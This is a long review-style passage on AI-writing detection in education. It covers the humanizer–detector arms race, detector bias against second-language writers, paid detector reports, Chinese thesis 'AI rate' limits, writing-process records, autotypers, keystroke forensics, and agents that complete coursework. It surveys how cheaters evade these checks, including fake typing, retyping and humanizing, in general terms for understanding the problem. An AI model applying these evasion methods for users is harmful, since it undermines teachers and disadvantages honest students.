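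A detector company collects the output of a new humanizer, retrains its classifier on that output, and releases the new version if it doesn't flag too many human texts. The humanizer company then adjusts its tool until enough of its output passes the new detector, and the detector company has to collect samples again. GPTZero and Turnitin have updated their detectors to catch humanized text, and Turnitin now tracks about 150 humanizers, according to GradPilot.

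Nobody seems to have measured how long one round of this cycle takes, but the technical part could be quick. Masrour and colleagues changed their classifier's behaviour using no more text than a basic one-month subscription to each humanizer allowed. Open-weight humanizers are even easier to train against, because a detector company can download them and generate as much training text as it likes.

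The slow part of updating a detector is deciding what to release. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect humanizers with near-perfect accuracy, but that it hasn't released them because they flag too many human texts. Turnitin launched its first AI detector in April 2023, just after the paraphrasing experiments showed that detectors could be evaded, and added bypasser detection 28 months later. It spent part of that time on an earlier update against word spinners.

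The public leaderboards could be used to measure how quickly detectors and humanizers adapt to each other. Saving each month's humanized texts and running them through the same detectors every month afterwards would show how quickly detectors caught up with a given version of a humanizer. Testing new texts from the same tools would show how quickly the humanizers recovered. The leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used publishes its outputs, so retesting the saved texts would cost little beyond the detector fees.

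Much of the burden of this delay falls on teachers, who can't tell from a low score whether the student wrote the essay or the detector is a version behind. The delay also hurts students who follow the rules in classes where grades are relative. Users of humanizers take a risk too, because they don't know which version of the detector their university runs, and an advertised 99% success rate applies, at best, to a detector that may since have changed.

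A university can recheck an essay years after a student submits it, just as later searches for tortured phrases caught papers that had already passed peer review. Universities could run old essays through each new detector, but they would again get false positives. At its default threshold, a classifier like DAMAGE would flag about 340 of 10,000 honest essays, and those students would have to defend work they might barely remember writing.

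### Rewritten text in the human training data

A detector learns what human writing looks like from texts labelled human. If some of those texts are humanized AI writing, it learns to pass the kind of text it should catch. Screening new texts with the current detector doesn't solve this, because the humanized texts that get through are the ones it already misses. Adding them to the human training examples would reinforce its errors.

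One common training step would make this worse. To reduce false positives, Masrour and colleagues searched a large collection of human writing for texts that their detector flagged as AI-generated, and added these to the training data with the label "human". Nearly all such flags are mistakes when the writing predates ChatGPT. In a collection from 2025, some would be correct, and the same step would train the detector to classify those AI-generated texts as human.

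Masrour and colleagues began with human texts from before 2022. For their tests, Jabarian and Imas used human writing from before 2020, and Epoch AI used passages published before November 2022. These cut-offs keep out AI text, but people now write about new subjects, and some have picked up phrases from chatbots. A detector trained only on old writing could therefore mistake ordinary current prose for AI text.

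The August 2026 study shows how hard it is to tell these problems apart. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 8.9% of the recent ones. Most of the flagged authors may have used AI, or some may just write the way people now write, and Karr and colleagues had no way to find out. A detector company collecting recent human writing for its training data faces the same uncertainty about every text, unless somebody watched the author write it.

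It is unknown how much contaminated text would weaken a detector. The DAMAGE experiment suggests that small amounts can matter, since less than 1% of the training data raised the catch rate for humanized essays from 73% to 97%. But those texts were correctly labelled and the researchers repeated them 18 times, whereas stray humanized essays in a large collection would not be repeated this way. A simple, direct test would be to train the same classifier several times on human text with a growing share of humanized essays mislabelled as human, and see when it starts to miss them.

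## Writers who change honest work to avoid false accusations

Some people who use humanizers wrote their essays themselves but fear that a detector will flag them as AI-generated. Early research on second-language writers gave them good reason to worry. The best detectors now wrongly flag far fewer essays, but students usually don't know how often their university's software is wrong, so many take precautions.

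### Bias against second-language writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

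The researchers attributed the false flags to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the words. Writers with a limited English vocabulary tend to choose common, predictable words. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had reworked both sets, so these detectors evidently reacted more to vocabulary than to whether AI was involved. The researchers noted that honest second-language writers might, paradoxically, need AI to avoid being accused of using it.

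"GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers" describes its work as a pilot study, with small samples and detectors mostly built on GPT-2. It also compared exam candidates with 13-year-olds, so the groups differed in more than native language.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, asked the same question about Czech. Essays by foreign learners had higher perplexity than essays by Czech schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but misspelt words and wrong endings make it less so. In Czech, which has many word endings, the errors had the larger effect. The researchers found no systematic bias against foreign learners in three kinds of detector, one of them commercial. The simplest detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the children's, a difference that could be due to chance. Genre affected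 its results much more than native language. It flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, probably because it had been trained on newspapers, magazines and books.

This doesn't show that detectors of English text are unbiased. When Al Ali and colleagues measured the 2023 English essays with a newer model, the TOEFL essays still had the lower perplexity.

Free English-language detectors can still be very unreliable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) collected 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, each before and after correction by a professional editor. About 105,000 dated from 2018 to 2022, when hardly any could have involved a chatbot. On these, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The extremes arose partly because the researchers used one fixed threshold for every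 detector. The study had no comparison group of native speakers.

The editing raised the share of older documents that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the share flagged by a classifier called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%. A student who has a tutor or editor correct an essay therefore can't predict whether its detection score will rise or fall.

### Current false positive rates

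Detector companies reply that errors on human writing are now rare. Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 1%, according to The Young Reporter (2026), a student publication in Hong Kong. Karr and colleagues cite similar claims by Pangram and GPTZero. Turnitin has reported a significant gap in false positive rates between second-language and native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026).

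Independent tests largely support these claims for the leading commercial products. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT. The researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave them free access, but its staff did not run the study. In the 2025 cycle, the detector flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Given the low false positive rates in the earlier cycles, most of that gap probably reflects greater use of AI by international applicants.

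In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts (0.02%), but it also missed 27% to 45% of the abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field.

Other results are less reassuring. Researchers who tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on academic abstracts in 2025 found that the most accurate tools were also the most biased against non-native authors, according to the news site iHLS. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments, though a sample that size could also produce none if the true rate were nearly 2%. It concludes that error rates still vary widely and are worst for students who learned English later. In Karr and colleagues' sample of recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry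 and 26.6% in theology. Some of the theologians may have used AI, but texts with more long words and academic vocabulary also tended to score higher.

Autistic writers have reported similar trouble. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 33,000 Reddit posts cut to 300 words. It flagged 1.7% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% from general forums. The difference is small and the researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic, so this is weak evidence about the software universities use today.

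Even a low false positive rate adds up over a degree. If a student submits 30 honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of such essays at random, the chance of at least one false flag is about 26%. At Pangram's rate of 0.02%, the chance is 0.6%. In practice, errors are unlikely to be random, because a writer whose style triggers the software once will probably trigger it again, so most students would never be falsely flagged and a few would be flagged repeatedly.

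The few writers who are falsely accused can find it hard to clear their names. HEPI describes a case in which the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld a student's complaint. The university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In July 2025 the ombudsman published summaries of four cases about alleged AI use. Three involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld three of the complaints at least in part. Four published cases can't show how often universities get such cases wrong.

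Human readers can penalise honest writers too. Isley and colleagues gave admissions staff essays of which about half were probably AI-written. Staff thought some essays were more likely AI than human, and GPTZero classified about a third of these as not AI-generated. Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay.

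### What honest writers do about it

Most of the evidence on how honest writers respond comes from interviews. NBC News reported in January 2026 that American students were deliberately writing worse, recording themselves as they worked and running their essays through humanizers, all to avoid accusations. *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan an essay before submission and show which passages to rewrite.

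Dadland Maye, who teaches writing at the City University of New York, described several students who adapted to avoid false accusations of using AI in a Chronicle of Higher Education essay that Techdirt quotes at length. One began using AI tools only after hearing that em dashes might set off detectors, and ran her own writing through them to see how it would register. Another, falsely accused in a different course, subscribed to several AI tools to learn how detection worked. A third spent hours rephrasing original sentences that detectors had flagged, and told Maye, "I revise and revise." Techdirt's writer adds an example from their own family, in which a school's software scored a child's essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story as 18% AI-written. The score fell to 0% when the child replaced "devoid" with "without".

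Simpler prose probably does not protect writers as a general rule. It worked for "devoid", and Karr and colleagues' finding about long words also suggests that it can help. But in Liang and colleagues' experiment, simplifying the American essays made the detectors of 2023 flag over half of them. The effect depends on the software, which advice from classmates or social media rarely takes into account.

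Nobody seems to have measured how many honest students do these things. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Tabach (2026), *Can Humans Detect AI?*, in which 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help. Twelve were warned that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. They copied from the chatbot almost as much as the others did, and their texts did not differ from the others' on any feature that Tabach measured. Readers picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of pairs, but with so few writers, one or two people's styles could explain that result. Writers faced no consequences if their text was flagged, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a student with a degree at stake would behave.

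Researchers have measured writers' worry about false accusations better than they have measured how writers change their work in response. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that 31.9% of students' posts about AI discussed detectors, compared with 20.4% of teachers' posts. Some of the students had never been accused but feared they would be.

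YouGov surveyed 2,373 students at UK universities in October and November 2025 for Studiosity, a company that sells writing feedback to universities. Studiosity's *Student Wellbeing* (2026) gives the result that three-quarters of students who used AI in their studies felt some stress about detectors wrongly flagging them. Times Higher Education called this "significant stress", which overstates it:

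| Stress about a wrongful flag | Share of students who use AI |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Slight | 37% |
| Moderate | 23% |
| Very stressed | 10% |
| Extremely stressed | 5% |

Across all nine countries in Studiosity's (2026) survey, 77% of AI users felt some stress about being wrongly flagged. The share was 81% among international students and 74% among domestic students. When asked to choose the three most stressful things about using AI, 52% chose a false accusation of cheating, while no more than 15% chose getting caught cheating.

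These figures cover only students who use AI, so they don't show how worried other students are. Many of the students who use AI do so in ways their university allows, so their fear of a wrongful flag can be honest. The poll also doesn't show what any of the students did about that fear.

### Buying a detector score

Students often can't use their university's AI detector to check an essay before submitting it, and a market has grown up to sell them access. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), who teach English at the City University of Hong Kong, write in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that for a few dollars a student can buy a report from the same software the university uses. Sellers on popular shopping sites offer single reports, bulk purchases and monthly subscriptions, and many raise their prices when final essays are due. Students edit the essay until the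 score looks safe before submitting it, and some buy several reports on the same essay.

How the sellers get access is unclear. Moorhouse and Jia don't know how large the market is either, but the practice seems to them to be becoming common, based on the number of sellers and their own conversations with students and colleagues.

The service is risky for honest buyers. Sellers promise the software won't store the essay, but comments from unhappy customers suggest it sometimes does. When it does, the university's own check finds a complete match, and a student who paid to avoid a false accusation of using AI is falsely accused of plagiarism.

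Selling detector reports to students also removes an advantage of restricting access to detectors. In Sadasivan and colleagues' 2023 experiments, evasion was easier when the person rewriting a text could check several versions against the detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 150 of them AI-written, about 94% of the detector's flags were correct. If the AI users bought reports and edited until the detector caught only 20% of their essays, it would flag 30 of those essays and 8.5 honest ones, and only 78% of the flags would be correct. Honest students who had not bought a report would make up a larger share of those accused.

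Moorhouse and Jia are most troubled by the effect on learning. Students they have spoken to now revise mainly to lower an AI-detection score, sometimes by adding grammatical mistakes on purpose, when they should be using revision to improve their arguments.

### Limits on a thesis's "AI rate" in China

Some Chinese universities set a maximum "AI rate" for theses, which is the percentage of the text that a detector estimates is AI-generated. Tianjin University of Science and Technology set a 40% limit for undergraduate theses in 2024 and kept it for 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Other universities chose limits as low as 15%, and students who exceed them risk delayed graduation or expulsion, according to Mezha's *Chinese students use AI tools to outsmart AI detectors*, which summarises reporting by the technology magazine Rest of World.

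Businesses soon began selling a service that lowers the AI rate. One online store with more than 50 sales a day charged 32 yuan ($4.45) for a 5,000-word thesis, according to China Daily (2025). Rest of World's report, republished by Scroll.in, found that some companies whose software checks theses also sell this service. It also describes students complaining on social media that they had turned work they were proud of into awkward, childlike sentences.

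Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Students, the New Tactic Against AI Checks* describes a student who had written most of her dissertation herself. She spent eight hours editing it to lower its AI-detection score from 17% to 14%, then paid 360 yuan ($50) for a rewriting service. A journalism student whose university had a 20% limit told China Daily that she had used AI to summarise interviews she had conducted herself, then followed tutorials on lowering the score.

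A percentage limit would leave room for error if the software's errors were scattered at random. Suppose it wrongly marked one honest paragraph in 50 at random. An honest thesis of 100 paragraphs would then have an AI rate of about 2% and would almost never reach 15%. An honest thesis that does reach 15% must therefore contain something that triggers the software repeatedly, such as the standard phrasing of its field. Its author would have to change that style throughout, which may explain why eight hours of editing achieved so little.

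The limit can also discourage improvements. A law graduate in Zhejiang told Yicai Global in *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* that supervisors rarely suggest substantial changes to a final draft, because even a small revision could push the thesis over the limit. This is one person's account, but making the score a condition of graduating would naturally encourage such caution.

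All this reporting is about individuals, and no outlet says what share of theses fail the check or how many of those failures are mistaken. State media and independent outlets both describe the limits and the paid services, so it is well established that both exist.

### What a humanizer's traces can prove

Traces of a humanizer are weaker evidence of cheating when more honest students use humanizers, and nobody has measured how many do. If, hypothetically, 30% of the 150 students who submitted AI essays and 5% of the 850 honest students used one, there would be 45 dishonest users and about 43 honest ones. An accusation based on the traces alone would then be right about half the time.

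Humanizing an honest essay can also make an AI flag accurate. Many humanizers are language models that reword whole sentences, so their output is partly AI writing. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. If a student writes an essay and then humanizes it, a flag could therefore be correct by GPTZero's definition. The student may also have broken a rule against AI rewriting, even though they didn't have AI write the essay for them. Masrour and colleagues trained their classifier to label such essays as human, so two detectors could disagree about the same essay while both work as intended.

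Defensive writing also makes detection harder. AI users edit their text to look human, while honest writers drop the em dashes and confident phrasing that they think look like AI. Both groups aim for a low detector score, sometimes with the same tools. Sadasivan and colleagues' upper limit on detector performance falls as human and AI writing become more alike, which they expected to happen as models improved. Honest writers who fear detectors may also be causing it by changing how they write.

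An honest student therefore needs evidence from outside the text, and universities don't always consider it. In January 2026 a New York court refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a student whom Adelphi University had found guilty of plagiarism in a case involving alleged AI use. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court concluded that the university had failed to consider the student's evidence. Students who record themselves writing are preparing for such disputes.

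## Records of the writing process and software that imitates typing, 2025 and 2026

While some students filmed themselves to prove they had written their own essays, many teachers began checking how those essays were written. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, *Google Docs Draftback to See Typing History* (Keeler, 2022) recommended a browser extension that replays the edits to a Google document, so that teachers could follow students' progress or catch plagiarism. ASCD, an American association for educators, later published the rules of a course whose students had to write every draft in one Google document, give the teaching team access to it and account for anything they pasted in.

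A process record has two advantages over a detector. It doesn't depend on style, so plain vocabulary shouldn't count against a second-language writer. A humanizer can also change every sentence of a chatbot's essay, but if the student pastes the result, it will still appear in the document all at once.

### What each tool records

In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven commercial tools with their own writing platform. They relied on the companies' public documentation, so the comparison covers what the tools are supposed to record. The table describes three of those tools and ordinary version history. The last column lists what each should show if 1,000 words appeared at once.

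| Record | What it contains | 1,000 words pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Version history in Google Docs or Word | Earlier versions of the document, with times | The text is missing from one version and complete in the next |
| Draftback | A replay of the edits, with statistics | The text appears in a single step |
| Grammarly Authorship | Typing, pasting, AI assistance, a replay | A pasted block, labelled by its likely origin |
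| Turnitin Clarity | Typing, pasting, AI assistance, a replay, unusual patterns | A pasted block, in a report to the instructor |

Clarity works inside assignments that the instructor sets up with rules on AI use, while Authorship works in the programs students already write in. Mills tried Authorship before its launch in 2024, and *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* describes a report that gives the time spent on the document and labels each passage as human-authored, AI-generated, "sourced" or "unverified".

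Those labels can be wrong. In November 2025, Plagiarism Today reported that Grammarly was still working on labelling text from Google's Gemini correctly. The record may also not be connected to the company's other tools. GPTZero sells a browser extension with a writing log, an AI assistant and an AI detector. When Zhu and colleagues had the assistant generate text in June 2026, the detector rated it as human. That was one manual check, but it suggests that the detector did not use the extension's information about where the text came from.

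A New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star gives the example of a thousand words appearing at 11:59 pm. That is a good reason to ask a student questions, but it doesn't prove AI use, because the student may have written the essay in another program. Process Feedback's *How to Identify AI-Assisted Writing Patterns* warns that dictation can also look like pasting, since the words arrive in chunks. Process Feedback makes a tool that records the writing process and says its tool can recognise dictation in Google Docs.

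The records are most informative when students have no reason to fake them. Grammarly's *A University of Florida Professor Stopped Fighting AI in His Classroom* (2026) describes a course in which 310 students had to revise an AI-generated draft until it expressed their own views. They could submit the draft unchanged for full credit if they explained why. Authorship reports showed that students kept about 76% of the draft on average, and that only two changed nothing. Students who wrote more of their own text also took longer. Grammarly has a product to sell, but a survey could hardly have measured this, because few students remember how many of a chatbot's words they kept. The result is weak evidence about courses that forbid AI, where a student could lose a degree over a revealing record.

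### Autotypers

An autotyper enters the essay gradually, which removes the most obvious sign, a sudden block of text. Some also add typing errors, corrections, deletions and revisions. The version history then shows a document that grew over hours, and the replay resembles a person writing. Proctorio, which sells exam monitoring software, calls this "AI process simulation".

Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, summarises the New York Times investigation published in June 2026. The newspaper's reporters found that the TikTok and YouTube tutorials that promote humanizers also promote autotypers. In one video, an influencer with 6.5 million TikTok followers showed an app making a ChatGPT essay look naturally written. The video carried no advertising label, although the influencer had earlier identified himself as a paid partner of the app. Another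 seller told customers who were tired, busy or out with friends that "the document looks like you wrote it."

These products seem easy to make. One was registered to a medical school professor, who told the newspaper that his teenage son had developed and marketed it. The app and its social media accounts disappeared after the reporters got in touch.

The investigation established that the market is crowded, but not how many students use the software. Sellers' videos are poor evidence of student use because they show what companies hope to sell. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Superhuman, the company that makes Grammarly and so sells to both sides, told the newspaper that the race between detection and evasion was "ultimately, a dead end."

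### Telling composing from copying

A student can get around the same records without software by reading a chatbot's essay on one screen and typing it on another. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) cites an average typing speed of 52 words per minute, at which 1,000 words take about 19 minutes, so an autotyper saves less work than its advertisements suggest. A version history would show the retyped essay growing steadily, with no paste, and an authorship tool would correctly count the words as typed by a person.

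A detailed keystroke log might still show that the student was copying. People who are composing tend to type in shorter bursts, pause for longer and revise more than people who are copying. Researchers were studying this difference before ChatGPT because of concerns about students paying others to write their essays. In *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics* (2019), 62 university students wrote freely, retyped someone else's text and retyped their own.

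Early results looked strong. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports that keystroke classifiers were over 95% accurate in a controlled experiment and over 90% accurate in a large-scale assessment. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) cites a study by Crossley and colleagues that distinguished retyped essays from original ones with 99% accuracy.

Students using a chatbot were harder to recognise. In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024) recorded the typing of 40 students as they answered questions, once on their own and once with the internet and tools such as ChatGPT. They trained a neural network on these logs and two older collections. On people whose typing it had never seen, the network was right 64% to 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It misjudged roughly 40%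 of the honest texts and 40% of the assisted ones.

Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study with better methods, *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). They collected one set of keystroke logs from students who retyped ChatGPT's answers and another from 90 students who reworded them. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of copied texts caught with the share of flags that are right. The best model scored 91 on retyped answers, and the three models scored between 76 and 87 on reworded ones.

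The scores fell to between 54 and 88 when the models judged logs from a collection they had not trained on. For comparison, a detector that flags every text would score 67 if half the texts were copied. A school that bought such a detector would face a similar problem, because its students, keyboards and assignments would differ from those in the training data.

The largest test of keystroke analysis under real conditions comes from Duolingo, whose English exam people take at home under video supervision. The exam blocks pasting, so anyone with a chatbot's answer has to type it in. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses 12,000 answers that human supervisors judged to be copied, based on video evidence and an AI detector's result, and 126,000 answers from tests with no violations. Its model uses how long each key stays down, the gaps between keys,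 deletions and the cursor's position, but not which letters people type.

The model's AUROC was 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 41% of the copied answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 150 of them AI-written, it would catch only 62 of the 150 if the students had retyped them all, and it would wrongly flag 8 or 9 of the honest essays. About 88% of its flags would be right. Duolingo gives the result to a human reviewer as one piece of evidence.

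The risk of a false alarm for honest test-takers also varied by region. The model wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean tests from North America, 1.5% from southern Asia and 2.8% from eastern Asia. Niu and colleagues call these differences small, and some of the people flagged may have copied without a supervisor noticing. But if the labels are right, honest test-takers in eastern Asia were about 12 times as likely to be flagged as those in North America. People had hoped that process records would avoid the bias of text detectors, but these results suggest that each tool needs to be checked for it.

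A five-minute exam answer is also much simpler than coursework. A student may write an essay over three weeks, on a laptop and a phone, with quotations copied from books, and none of these experiments measured this kind of writing.

Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, proposes measuring how strongly a writer's pauses correlate with the difficulty of the wording, which should depend less on typing speed. People who are composing pause longer before difficult or unusual wording because they are still working it out. This correlation was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A simple classifier combined an approximation of this measure with six others. On data from 4,971 writers, it distinguished composing from a mix of copying and forged timing with an AUROC of 0.83, which is too weak to justify accusing anyone.

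A student's earlier typing may be an unreliable baseline for judging their later work. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cites research in which only a few features of a writer's typing stayed even moderately stable from one essay question to the next. A student who pauses more often than last month may be answering a harder question.

Some students take only ideas from a chatbot. *NIRVANA* (2026), a study of how students use ChatGPT for essays, describes a participant who pasted the essay question into ChatGPT, took ideas from the answer and wrote the whole essay alone. Judged by the editing record, this student was among those who led their own writing. The researchers could see ChatGPT's influence only because they had also saved the conversation, which a teacher normally can't do.

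### Detecting simulated typing

To test whether software can recognise forged typing, Mehta and colleagues generated artificial keystroke logs and ran them through their three models. Two of the models classified more than 93% of the forgeries as honest writing, but detected every one after being retrained on similar forgeries. The third model detected them all without retraining, though it was much less accurate than the others at judging ordinary typing from unfamiliar people. As with humanizers, retraining worked very well against forgeries of a known kind, but the researchers warn that it may not work against others.

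Zhu and colleagues tested their platform's detector on 17 sessions in which people wrote an essay and 20 in which an AI agent operated the browser and typed one. The detector caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and flagged none of the human ones, but with so few human sessions, the true false positive rate could be as high as 16%. The test didn't include a commercial autotyper, which may type quite differently from an agent.

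Thomas says in *Which Autotyper Detection Software Is Best?*, a page on GPTZero's website, that the company's replay tool scores typing patterns to show how likely it is that a person produced a document. There seems to be no independent test of that tool or of any other detector of commercial autotypers. A school that buys one therefore relies on the company's claims about its accuracy, as schools did when Turnitin announced bypasser detection without giving error rates.

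### Agents and browsers that do the coursework

A person using an autotyper still has to get the essay, open the document and submit the work, but an AI agent can do all of that by operating the browser. The New York Times described TikTok videos about Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. In one, a young woman shows it completing a five-page lab report for her. Perplexity said it had cut ties with an advertising agency that had "taken liberties", and had reminded its partners to promote responsible uses. Comet can also format citations and make study guides, so a college that banned it outright would lose uses that many teachers accept.

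Students can get answers to test questions even from an ordinary browser. The Markup (2025) reported that struggling students of Dustin Stevenson, a high school English teacher in Los Angeles, suddenly began to get A's. One of them showed him Google Lens, a visual search tool that Google had made easier to use in Chrome. The student places a bubble over a question, and an AI answer appears in a sidebar without the student typing anything or leaving the page.

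Exam software usually responds by blocking pasting, keeping the exam window open or stopping students from changing tabs. Kundu and colleagues describe these measures as falling short. They work against students who leave the test to find an answer, but a sidebar can show the answer beside the test. Blocking pasting also does not stop an agent that types.

Companies and researchers who make writing platforms acknowledge large gaps in what their records can show. Zhu and colleagues say their platform can detect when a writer leaves the page but not which website, program or device the writer turns to. It can't rule out that somebody copied AI text from another screen, dictated it or sent it through a second device. Process Feedback says it is hard to tell from its report alone when an AI agent is imitating a particular student. Proctorio says a version history shows how a document developed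 but doesn't confirm who wrote it.

### The cost to people who write honestly

Keystroke logs can identify the people who typed them. Mehta and colleagues cite research showing that 100 keystrokes are enough to pick a person out of a database of 1,000. Condrey's system rounds its timings to the nearest few thousandths of a second to make this harder, but he estimated the effect from earlier studies rather than measuring it.

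Being recorded can also change the writing. In *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, Watkins imagines a writer who avoids long words because a teacher might see the failed attempts to spell them. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. Those who read the finished records rated them 4.36 out of 5 on fairness and trust. Those who wrote while the platform recorded them gave an average of 3.73 on different questions, including how anxious it made them. In *Surveillance Tools for Academic Integrity and Writing Assessment in Palestinian Higher Education*, Ujvari and Odeh count Draftback as a surveillance tool, although its users mostly think of it as a way to replay drafts.

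Checking the records takes time too. A teacher with 120 students who spends five minutes on each replay needs ten hours per assignment, not counting any follow-up conversations. Checking only the essays that software flags as unusual would take much less time but would bring back the problem of false positives.

Students who draft on paper pause and revise little when they type up their work, because they are copying their own words. In one of the older collections that Kundu and Mehta used to train their detectors, participants wrote short texts and then retyped them, and the researchers used the retyped versions as examples of dishonest work. A student who writes a careful draft by hand and then types it up would look just like those examples.

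Condrey lists other people whose typing can mislead a detector, including those who dictate, blind people who use screen readers, people with impaired movement, children, and slow typists who pause between letters. Second-language writers may pause to find words even when copying. A school would need to offer many of these people another way to prove they wrote their work, and students shouldn't have to disclose a disability to use it.

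### Supervised writing and oral examination

Teachers can avoid most of these problems by watching students write. The Learning Agency, which works on education research, reports that some American teachers have moved more writing into class so that students have less opportunity to use AI at home. The teacher then doesn't need to infer from pauses whether a student is copying, and students can write on paper.

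Supervision through a camera is weaker. Duolingo records video, shares the test-taker's screen and monitors the keyboard and mouse, yet it still collected thousands of copied answers in less than seven months of 2024. The supervisors caught those, but nobody knows how many they missed. Niu and colleagues describe helpers who complete the test for paying customers through remote-control software or extra equipment that the webcam doesn't show. They built a system that looks for the same person's typing and mouse movements across many tests. It linked 89% of the pairs of tests taken by the same person, with a false positive rate of 1%. Those pairs came from ordinary people who had taken the test more than once, because confirmed cases of paid helpers were too rare to use. A professional helper might type differently on purpose.

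Classroom writing also tests different skills from a long essay. An hour is enough to show whether a student can build a paragraph, but it doesn't give them time to find sources, change an argument after a week's reading or rewrite a weak section. Some good writers do badly when watched. Watkins, who teaches writing, says his supervised work was never his strongest.

A compromise is to keep the essay and check a small part of it in person. Process Feedback sells process reports, but it says the most dependable way to confirm authorship is to meet the student briefly and ask for a similar short piece of writing on the spot. A large mismatch deserves an explanation, though an essay revised over three weeks should be better than a paragraph written in ten minutes.

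In an oral examination, the teacher asks the student to explain and defend the essay instead. This can expose a student who submitted a chatbot's text without reading it, and it gives an honest student a chance to explain a strange record. But a student who has studied an AI-written essay carefully may answer well, and one who wrote the essay may answer badly out of nervousness, particularly in a second language. At 15 minutes each, examining 120 students would take 30 hours, three times as long as the replays. Much of that time would be spent on students nobody suspects, unless the teacher examines only some of them and finds a fair way to choose.

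## Hidden AI use in jobs, online studies, peer review and influence campaigns

Teachers can ask students to write in front of them, but clients, survey researchers and conference organisers can rarely supervise people this way. The penalties for hiding AI use also vary widely. A freelancer may lose a client, a paid survey-taker a few dollars, a scientist a paper, and a propagandist a set of accounts.

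### What admitting AI use costs

People have a reason to hide AI use even where no rule forbids it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The transparency dilemma*) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The cases included a professor who graded with AI and a job applicant who used it for a cover letter. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, disclosure lowered students' trust in the professor by 16%, investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI use in their advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%.

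The penalty appeared however the disclosure was worded, whether it was compulsory or voluntary, and even when people already knew about the AI use. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to audiences seeing work done with AI as less legitimate.

The researchers' findings suggest that people lose more trust if someone else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. Someone who cares only about being trusted therefore gains by hiding AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from exposure. If a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 40% by being exposed, hiding preserves more trust on average unless exposure is more likely than not. The 40% is invented, but most clients have few ways of finding out, so the real chance of exposure is probably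 much lower than half. Under a rule that relies on declarations, people have to accept a certain loss of trust to avoid a larger but unlikely one.

The trust penalty for disclosing AI use may not be universal or permanent. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news writing, found that some AI disclosures did not reduce readers' trust. Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

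### Under-reporting to researchers

People also hide AI use from researchers who have no power to punish them. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) report in *Underreporting of AI Use* that surveys of the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points in their estimates of AI use. To find out whether embarrassment could explain this, they asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. Psychologists use such indirect questions because people often say about others what they won't admit about themselves. The students reported AI use 30 points higher for their peers than for themselves.

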